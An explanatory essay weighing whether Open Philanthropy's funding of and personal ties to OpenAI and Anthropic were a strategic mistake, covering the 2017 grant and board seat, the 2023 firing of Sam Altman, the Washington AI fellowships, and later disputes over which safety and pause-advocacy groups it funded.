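# Was Open Philanthropy's closeness to OpenAI and Anthropic a strategic mistake?

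## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the board seat it brought

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, work intended to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, including loss of human control. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after most of the events in dispute. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The couple had given away more than $4 billion with the organisation's help by the time Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name.

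Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, ran the latter at the time. Many people on all sides of the dispute come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good.

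A staff member first investigates a potential grant and writes a proposal. In 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna then questioned the proposal and gave final approval. Open Philanthropy described a grant as "recommended" once it had passed this stage, generally before due diligence and a grant agreement were complete. Good Ventures then paid. The foundation could refuse in principle, but a commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, recalled that it almost never did, which is unsurprising because Tuna had already approved the grants.

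OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a limited-profit structure in 2019. Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

People who call this closeness a strategic mistake mean different things by it, and evidence for one charge often has no bearing on another. There are four separate questions:

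- Did closeness change what the labs did? A board seat counts for something only if the lab behaved more safely than it would have without it.
- Did it speed up AI development, whether through money, staff or prestige?
- Did it bias grantmaking? Here the worry is conflict of interest, a personal, financial or social tie that could bias a decision, whether or not it does.
- Did it cost public trust, in the funder or in AI safety as a cause?

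The grant's effects on influence and speed both depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Whether the grant was a mistake also depends on what the people involved could have known at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the bet was reasonable.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* records the same sum. "General support" meant the money was not tied to a particular project. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would jointly oversee its safety and governance work.

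Open Philanthropy expected extra funding for OpenAI to do some good by itself, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to get close to an organisation in industry that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. Open Philanthropy reasoned that such labs would decide whether people could do safety research near the frontier at all, could make that research respectable, and would have a say in policy if transformative AI looked imminent.

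Karnofsky put it more bluntly in June 2017, at a San Francisco event whose transcript GiveWell (2017) published. He said that funders know how to build an academic field, but much of the talent and prestige in AI was in industry, and they could not make a grant to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, as they could to OpenAI. He called the OpenAI grant a "big risky swing" and said the aim was less to speed up the organisation than to help shape it. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

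OpenAI's $30 million grant was far larger than any other in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on AI risk for years, received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016, a sixtieth of that amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an increase in October 2017 to $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's grant. Two more general-support grants in 2019 and 2020 brought MIRI's total to about $14.6 million, just under half of what OpenAI received in a single grant. Across all its causes, Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $100 million in grants in 2016.

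Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the size of the grant. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of very large impact. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on risk. It considered plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, so it preferred a relationship that would help in many possible futures to a bet on one line of research. OpenAI also had other income, so the grant would not make it dependent on a single funder. The guess about OpenAI's importance was right, but the case for the grant depended on a minority board seat being enough to steer the company, which does not follow from that importance.

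Karnofsky described the general approach as "hits-based giving", in which a funder, like a venture capitalist, can accept nine failures in ten if the one success is big enough. By that standard, one disappointing grant is not a mistake. But the comparison with venture capital holds only if the worst outcome is losing the money. A grant to a company building a technology the funder considers dangerous can also cause harm, and the critics' case is mostly about that possibility.

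Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He was also one of the two people who approved grants, and he would take the board seat. Open Philanthropy did not mention any recusal. It also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisors to judge which labs led the field, without saying which ones. So at least some of the advisors it normally relied on to judge OpenAI worked there.

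None of this proves that the ties drove the decision. Very few leading labs could accept a grant, since Google owned DeepMind. Karnofsky also told the June audience that he had discussed the pros and cons at length with MIRI and with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on existential risk. He did not say what they had advised.

### Hoffman's objection: the price was an endorsement

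Some observers thought the seat was a bargain, since $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that an organisation with a billion dollars has little reason to sell a board seat for 3% of it. If the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

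In the comments under his post, Hoffman argued that if the grant materially enlarged OpenAI, it was scaling up an organisation he thought was increasing the danger, and if it did not, it bought endorsement. He was less concerned about people who already followed the subject than about a newcomer a year later. They would find OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, notice that the same funder supported the other safety groups, hear no criticism from any of them, and take the silence for consensus.

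One commenter, who disclosed a friendship with the person who was the main link between the two organisations, pushed back by asking why OpenAI would need legitimacy from a grantmaker when it already had famous founders, money and all the talent it wanted. She also offered innocent explanations, including that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat for free and charged only to make it easier to turn others away. Another commenter pointed out that backers had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash OpenAI had on hand. Hoffman found this plausible but replied that it only moved the grant to the other side of his dilemma.

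The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the money could have mattered a little and the seat a lot, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy believed. On endorsement, though, Open Philanthropy's own reasoning supports Hoffman. It kept MIRI's 2016 grant small partly because a large one might signal more approval than it intended. Yet when it explained the OpenAI grant, which was sixty times as large, it did not list unintended endorsement among the downsides. It wrote that safety research would gain legitimacy from a prestigious lab, and Hoffman's point was that the lab would gain legitimacy too.

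### Did the $30 million speed OpenAI up?

The charge that the grant fed a race to build dangerous AI became common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but a similar concern had been raised years earlier. At the June 2017 event, an audience member asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, given how much its work looked like an attempt at general AI. He replied that he had some concerns, but thought it misleading to picture safety research and capabilities research as racing each other. He argued that safety work gets more tractable as powerful AI gets closer, and that ten years of pure safety research before any progress in capabilities would be of questionable value. Anyone who believes that will not worry much about a modest speed-up, so Open Philanthropy did consider the risk but gave it little weight.

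In a January 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Karnofsky was more willing to concede the point. He said that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a net negative. He guessed that without it, a similar company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He also distinguished the value of OpenAI from the value of the grant, much of which had gone toward a role in the lab's early decisions. He did not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones, but he named no decision that the board seat had changed.

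The most detailed defence of the grant comes from Moskovitz, a donor, who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum when someone asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its board seat. The replies appear word for word in the comment history under his name. He had reviewed communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That claim is easy to accept, since OpenAI was more than a year old when the money arrived.

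Moskovitz also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. In that case, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial money. Alternatively, the first funders might have put in more, in which case the grant changed nothing. He hoped that taking part had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up.

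Critics in the thread replied that he was answering the wrong question. Most of them imagined an OpenAI that had less money, or had to take money on worse terms, and moved more slowly, rather than a world with no OpenAI. They argued that it would not have given up a board seat unless it needed the money. Moskovitz said that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had treated the offer as a friendly invitation which Open Philanthropy was free to decline. This weakens the idea that OpenAI was desperate for cash, but it doesn't answer Hoffman's question of what OpenAI wanted from the donor if it did not much need the money.

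One critic then put the case for a speed-up as a model. Research at the frontier is unpredictable, so picture it as drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract serious investment. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The effect of an extra $30 million then depends on how much the lab has already:

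| Other money available | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% | about 10 points |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about 0.001 points |

The critic made up the 1% figure as an extreme illustration, and conceded that the grant would matter little if OpenAI could draw on much more money. But the model does show that the disagreement is about how much of the founders' billion was really available. If most of it was only a promise, the grant could have mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its functional expenses, which implies a budget of a little over $30 million. The grant's $10 million a year is nearly a third of that, far more than the 3% widely quoted in 2017.

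Moskovitz rejected the urn analogy. He had watched many funding rounds as a board member of Vicarious, a pure AI research lab for most of its life, and raising money there took only an investor excited by the story and some smaller milestones. OpenAI needed to replace only $30 million, at any valuation, rather than raise a billion dollars, and it could in theory have called on its founders' pledges. One company is thin evidence, and Moskovitz was defending his own grant with records that outsiders cannot check. Still, he makes a good argument that OpenAI would have survived without the grant. The argument is weaker on whether the grant sped OpenAI up, because a lab that raises its next round easily may still have run fewer experiments in the meantime. The whole grant equalled about one year of OpenAI's spending at the 2017 rate, so lacking the money alone seems unlikely to have delayed it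 by more than a year.

In the thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), Ryan Greenblatt called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because it made OpenAI easier to influence and led to more emphasis on alignment. Nick Laing objected that even a 0.001% contribution to the race could outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt replied that he would gladly accept a 0.001% speed-up in exchange for a lab 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was far larger. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra 5% did good, but he said a decent counterargument could change his mind. Neither based these figures on measurements.

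Greenblatt's other estimate weakens the case for the grant more than he seems to have intended. He guessed that people with effective altruist motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a far larger effect than $30 million could buy. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them were there, but he named its implicit endorsement of OpenAI, and the staff who followed, as its main possible downside. Hoffman had warned of something similar six years earlier, but Greenblatt approved of the grant. If even a small share of those people took the job because a trusted funder had vouched for the lab, the endorsement did more to speed up AI than the money did.

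### The review that did not appear

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply at the end of the three years, before any renewal. Its follow-up questions were whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading labs, and how far the two organisations agreed on the risks. In the deeper review, it would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

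No such review seems to have been published. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, posted in July, Magnuson (2022) reported searching the funder's website and the forum without success, and nobody who replied could point to one. The annual report for 2020, the year the term ended, would have been a natural place for a review, but Karnofsky did not mention OpenAI in that report, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. He wrote that the organisation had "temporarily deprioritized" its work on evaluating impact in general. Open Philanthropy had promised to carry out reviews but not to publish them, so it may have done so privately.

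Magnuson also found no later grant to OpenAI and inferred that the funder had not judged the lab a positive force. That inference is weak because, as Neel Nanda replied, OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere, so another grant would have been a poor use of charitable funds whatever one thought of the lab's conduct.

Moskovitz's short account is all that remains public on the first follow-up question. He was unsure what he could share for legal reasons, and noted that any individual's influence on a board is hard to establish. He wrote that, at a high level, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. This matches what Karnofsky had planned to do in 2017, but Moskovitz did not identify anything OpenAI did differently as a result.

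## How the OpenAI board seat was lost, and the scrutiny of 2023

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board for about four and a half years. He left in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, which would compete with OpenAI.

Karnofsky gave up the seat because the family tie that had brought Open Philanthropy closer to OpenAI in 2017 now connected him to a rival. It is hard to see how he could have stayed, since directors hear a company's confidential plans.

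OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining its board. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded from the start. Loeber speculated that Karnofsky had endorsed her as his replacement. The timing and her career make this plausible but do not confirm it.

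The 2017 arrangement seems to have given Open Philanthropy no lasting right to fill the seat. From late 2021, Open Philanthropy had at most a sympathetic former employee on the board, Toner, whose duty as a director was to OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

### How four directors came to fire Sam Altman

The board had eight members at the end of 2020 and six by the autumn of 2023: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner. The directors had argued for more than a year, partly over who should fill the vacant seats, according to press reporting that Willison excerpted in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

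The same reporting described an earlier, failed attempt to remove Altman. A senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push him out before they left to found Anthropic. Karnofsky was still a director then, though his relationship with the Amodeis would have made it awkward for him to take a side.

Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until departures from the board left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The other directors had their own complaints. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being told things.

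In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board (Fortune 2024). Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish the paper, and at one point he told Altman he supported removing her. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors (quoted in Willison 2023). If the directors shared this view, they had a reason to act quickly.

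Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not check its claims with several of the people it named, and later said it had not occurred to him to do so.

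The crisis itself took five days in November 2023:

- On Friday the 17th, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. They took Brockman off the board too, and he quit the company. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati became interim chief executive.
- Over the weekend the directors negotiated over Altman's return and also spoke to Anthropic. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
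- By Monday the 20th, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had offered to take Altman, Brockman and other staff into a new subsidiary. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly regretted his part in the firing.
- Late on Tuesday the 21st, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two newcomers, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

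The departing directors did get something. Neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained his board seat, and OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation.

### The reasons they gave, and what later evidence added

Many people assumed that the directors had fired Altman over the dangers of AI. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the board members' "religion" of effective altruism and wrote that its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI worldwide. In her first interview, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust, not AI safety, and was meant to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2024 she said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations from Altman, the four directors who fired him had all concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

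The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view of the motive. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's review in March 2024, but not the review itself. WilmerHale found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so the finding on his conduct calls for some caution. The criticism of the process is easier to accept, because Sutskever, who helped lead the firing, testified that it was rushed and that the board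 was inexperienced.

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business put most of the participants under oath. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed the memo and its central accusation (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Two senior colleagues, neither of whom had come from Open Philanthropy, thus supported the independent directors' complaint about Altman's honesty.

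Murati was an awkward witness, though, because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman yet was texting him during the ouster about how things were going ("Sam this is very bad", in one message that Fortune (2026) quoted). Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that her records mostly confused her own story. The directors had built their case largely on material from someone who did not publicly support the firing.

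KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. But the jury only had to decide Musk's claims, not whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### The talks with Anthropic

For anyone worried about Open Philanthropy's ties, the most damaging story is that the directors fired Altman and then tried to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, and there was some truth in it. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that a proposal came up that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

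Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Some accounts went further. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* stated that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger. Toner replied on social media that she was not the one who set up the call, and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the others as supportive.

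At the trial, Toner testified that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Lopatto (2026), reporting on the hearing, quoted her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". That is compatible with her earlier denial, since she could have considered the option without supporting it. Sutskever again confirmed that the talks took place. Who started the talks and how keen the other directors were are still disputed.

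Nothing in this testimony shows that Anthropic planned the firing or knew of it beforehand. The talks came afterwards, when the board urgently needed a chief executive, and Dario Amodei was an obvious candidate because he had led research at OpenAI. Even so, the ties made an innocent explanation less convincing. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each link: Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's association with it, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and her role at Anthropic. A director with no connection to the funder could have taken the same call without exposing the board to those questions.

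### Did the seat ever carry real power?

On one reading, the directors used the seat as intended. Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in how OpenAI behaved at critical moments, and the board was willing to overrule a chief executive it could not trust. The attempt failed because the directors carried it out badly, or because staff and investors had too much power.

Four of six directors voted to remove Altman. If someone loyal to him had held Toner's seat, the vote would have split three to three and failed. So the seat mattered, provided that Karnofsky helped Toner get it and that OpenAI would otherwise have appointed a director friendlier to Altman.

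This reading also needs an explanation of why a dispute about honesty counts as using the seat for safety. A decent answer is that a board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive misleads it, but the directors barely made that case in public while it could still have helped them. Their brief statement gave no examples, so employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, a very bad misjudgement for four directors about to fire the head of a famous company.

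Finally, the reading holds only if a better-run firing would have had a real chance of success. The directors could have checked the memo, secured Murati's public support, lined up a permanent successor and published their evidence on the first day. It is doubtful that these steps would have been enough, because the staff had other reasons to want Altman back. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

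The opposite reading is that the seat never carried real control. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft supplied the computing power and could hire everyone who left, so the directors could keep the nonprofit and still lose nearly everything that made it important. In a meeting after the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission.

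Toner's answer has some logic, since OpenAI's charter put benefit to humanity ahead of the company's survival. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made the related point at the trial that OpenAI needed massive computing power for commercial products, but not necessarily for its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But Toner's position was weak as a threat, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have kept building the same technology without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

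On this reading, the seat was a strategic mistake only if the funder had influence to lose, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the seat was powerless. Both can be true only if the funder's influence at OpenAI was informal, like the persuasion Moskovitz credited to Karnofsky, and an open fight then destroyed it. The fight does seem to have destroyed any such influence, since both directors with links to effective altruism circles, Toner and McCauley, were gone within a week. It is uncertain whether the funder had that influence in the first place, because little is known about what Karnofsky's persuasion achieved.

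Some people in effective altruism take a third view, that buying the seat was sensible and losing it was the mistake. Roughly half the board seemed sympathetic to AI safety at the start of 2023, and a year later only D'Angelo remained from that group, if he belonged in it at all. On this view, Open Philanthropy should have fought much harder to keep such a valuable position. This assumes it could have done something. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a lasting right to nominate a director in 2017, when OpenAI wanted the partnership, or chosen a representative with no family connection to OpenAI's staff. By 2021 it had much less to bargain with, because OpenAI had Microsoft's money. And a permanent right to one seat would not have stopped 700 employees from threatening to leave.

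The second reading fits the evidence on control better, though the directors did make their own position much worse, as the first reading holds. But in 2017 OpenAI was still a small nonprofit with no Microsoft investment, and a board seat there was worth more than it would be six years later. Open Philanthropy erred more by failing to plan for how the seat would lose value once OpenAI needed billions of dollars than by valuing it in the first place.

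### Politico and the fellows in Washington

A month before the crisis, Open Philanthropy had faced a nearly opposite accusation, that it was helping the leading labs. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, according to Fortune's summary of the findings (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

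One fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of such fellows, but many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest.

Critics feared that these placements had created a network focused on long-term risks, which would divert Congress from more immediate rules constraining technology companies. Licensing added to the worry, because a large lab can afford a licence more easily than a start-up or a university can. On this argument, rules that the funder sincerely wanted for safety could still protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. The funder's principal donor also had money in Anthropic.

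AI ethics researchers had been making the broader objection for some time. Timnit Gebru, who founded an independent research institute after a public break with Google, and her co-authors argued in March 2023 that talk of hypothetical future dangers drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for auditing facial recognition systems, has argued that policymakers too readily assume AI products work as advertised, when much of the damage comes from products that do not. If they are right, a Senate office that learns about AI mainly from people worried about superhuman systems may neglect people wrongly denied benefits by faulty systems.

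The fellowship's defenders are concerned that Congress knows too little about technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes how the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit behind the congressional fellowships, aims to build a supply of public servants who understand emerging technology. The need is real, and an office that knows more about AI is better placed to regulate present harms as well as future ones. But meeting that need doesn't resolve the complaint about who chooses and pays the experts, because a funder can influence policy without giving instructions if most of the people it supports already share its view of which risks matter.

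The placements are evidence of access, but they don't show that the labs benefited. Lazzaro gives no example of a fellow changing a bill in a lab's favour. She also compared the programme with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022, but those companies were lobbying for their own businesses. Open Philanthropy sold no AI and had worried about the technology's dangers since before OpenAI was an important company. Its conflict of interest was narrower, and came from its personal and financial ties to two labs that the new rules would cover.

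By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules for the most capable models, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These companies were mostly rivals or suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic, or investors in smaller firms, and they would have opposed rules that entrenched the two labs as strongly as rules that restrained everyone. Their opposition therefore does not prove that the funder's ideas failed to serve the industry. The campaign had some success. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models, now co-chaired the House task force on AI and said that he would need to know what the threat was before trying to stop it.

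## Whether ties to the labs shaped which groups got funded, 2023 to 2026

Holly Elmore spent about a decade in effective altruism, first as an organiser at Harvard and later at the research group Rethink Priorities. She left that job in 2023 to campaign for a pause on building more capable AI until developers can show that it is safe. She founded PauseAI US, which runs local groups, holds demonstrations and lobbies Congress, and is now its executive director.

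In a funding appeal that July, Elmore argued that AI safety groups relied too heavily on the labs' goodwill. Several people had told her they avoided doing things the companies disliked, for fear of losing their cooperation. She contrasted this with animal welfare, where groups that negotiate with food companies benefit from louder campaigners such as PETA. AI safety had almost no such campaigners, although an open letter calling for a six-month pause had just shown that the public would listen.

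In a late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy (public campaigning, lobbying or protest). By then she believed that its staff had lied to her because they were serving Anthropic's interests. She did not repeat the reasons, so readers cannot judge them, and the motive is her inference. She also had a stake, since the post asked for donations to PauseAI US.

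Elmore found money elsewhere, and named the Future of Life Institute (the nonprofit behind the open letter) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among her funders. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000, a little under half of the $440,000 annual budget Elmore had given for her three-person staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, so holding shares in Anthropic evidently does not stop every donor from funding a campaign to halt its work.

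A donor could also avoid protest groups for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI US and a separate group, Stop AI, faced questions after a man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. A funder worried about its reputation might not want to rely on the public to tell the two groups apart.

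### Habryka's complaint about reputation and politics

Oliver Habryka has made the most detailed case that Open Philanthropy's worries about reputation distort its grants. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. That movement tries to improve human reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism. In an October 2024 comment on LessWrong, Habryka wrote that almost nobody he credited with shaping the AI safety field could still get Open Philanthropy money for the work they thought most important.

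His list included MIRI, Lightcone itself, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants to people working on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022. Parts of the list were guesses, and he acknowledged some exceptions, such as the researcher Carl Shulman and the nonprofit FAR AI.

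Habryka argued that grantees learn to avoid controversy without being told to. He said Open Philanthropy could not publish the rules because admitting that it turned people away for being embarrassing would itself be embarrassing. Instead, a grantee who says strange things or annoys a potential ally gets less money at the next renewal, and others notice and become more careful. If he is right, rejection letters would contain little evidence of this, so the claim is hard to test.

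Habryka's accusation was different from Elmore's. He said that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, and blamed Dustin Moskovitz's involvement in Democratic politics rather than any conflict of interest. He thought grantees could criticise OpenAI freely, because Altman's firing had left no goodwill there to protect. He considered criticising Anthropic only "slightly risky", and thought concerns about reputation did more damage in other areas.

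But Habryka thought that telling Anthropic it was harmful or should stop would count against a grantee. PauseAI's whole message is that the labs should stop, so even on his milder account, Elmore's group would have been unusually hard to fund.

He developed the argument in a podcast, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he argued, Open Philanthropy could fund only projects that were obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

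Habryka has a large stake in this. Open Philanthropy cut its funding for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, and by October 2024 he was saying that Lightcone could not get any money from Open Philanthropy. He had also worked on rival ways of distributing donations. By 2026 he had a "$35m/quarter project to reform grantmaking", according to the introduction to *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*.

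Still, the donor, Good Ventures, confirmed much of the story. In 2024 it announced that it was leaving several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the reason was its leaders' lack of time and energy to engage with so many causes.

Moskovitz then argued with Habryka at length in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*. His comments are now anonymous, but some of the same text remains on his profile. He called "PR risk" too narrow a description, because his energy, attention and political influence were also limited. One burden he mentioned was anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work. He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it looked worthwhile on average.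 When Habryka called the new policy a blacklist, he replied that he had needed to draw it broadly because he could not know every grantee. He accepted that his decisions had created a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

Some readers of the podcast thought that "reputation" left out something important, a donor's sense of moral responsibility for what his money does. That is fair to Moskovitz, but makes little practical difference to a group that has lost its grant. Either way, his discomfort ruled out some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff might have made.

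Loyalty to a lab also doesn't easily explain the other areas that Good Ventures left or declined to enter. They included research on whether digital minds could matter morally, work on wild animal welfare, and work on farmed shrimp welfare, which Anthropic had no obvious interest in stopping.

In the LessWrong comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said he thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from Good Ventures' constraints, though he was much less confident of that. He added that it would probably be good for the world if Holden Karnofsky still ran Open Philanthropy. Another commenter read about four years of grants and found that nearly all those that looked useful for superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. These are subjective judgments, but they fit badly with Elmore's theory. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so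 if loyalty to Anthropic were the main problem, his departure should have helped.

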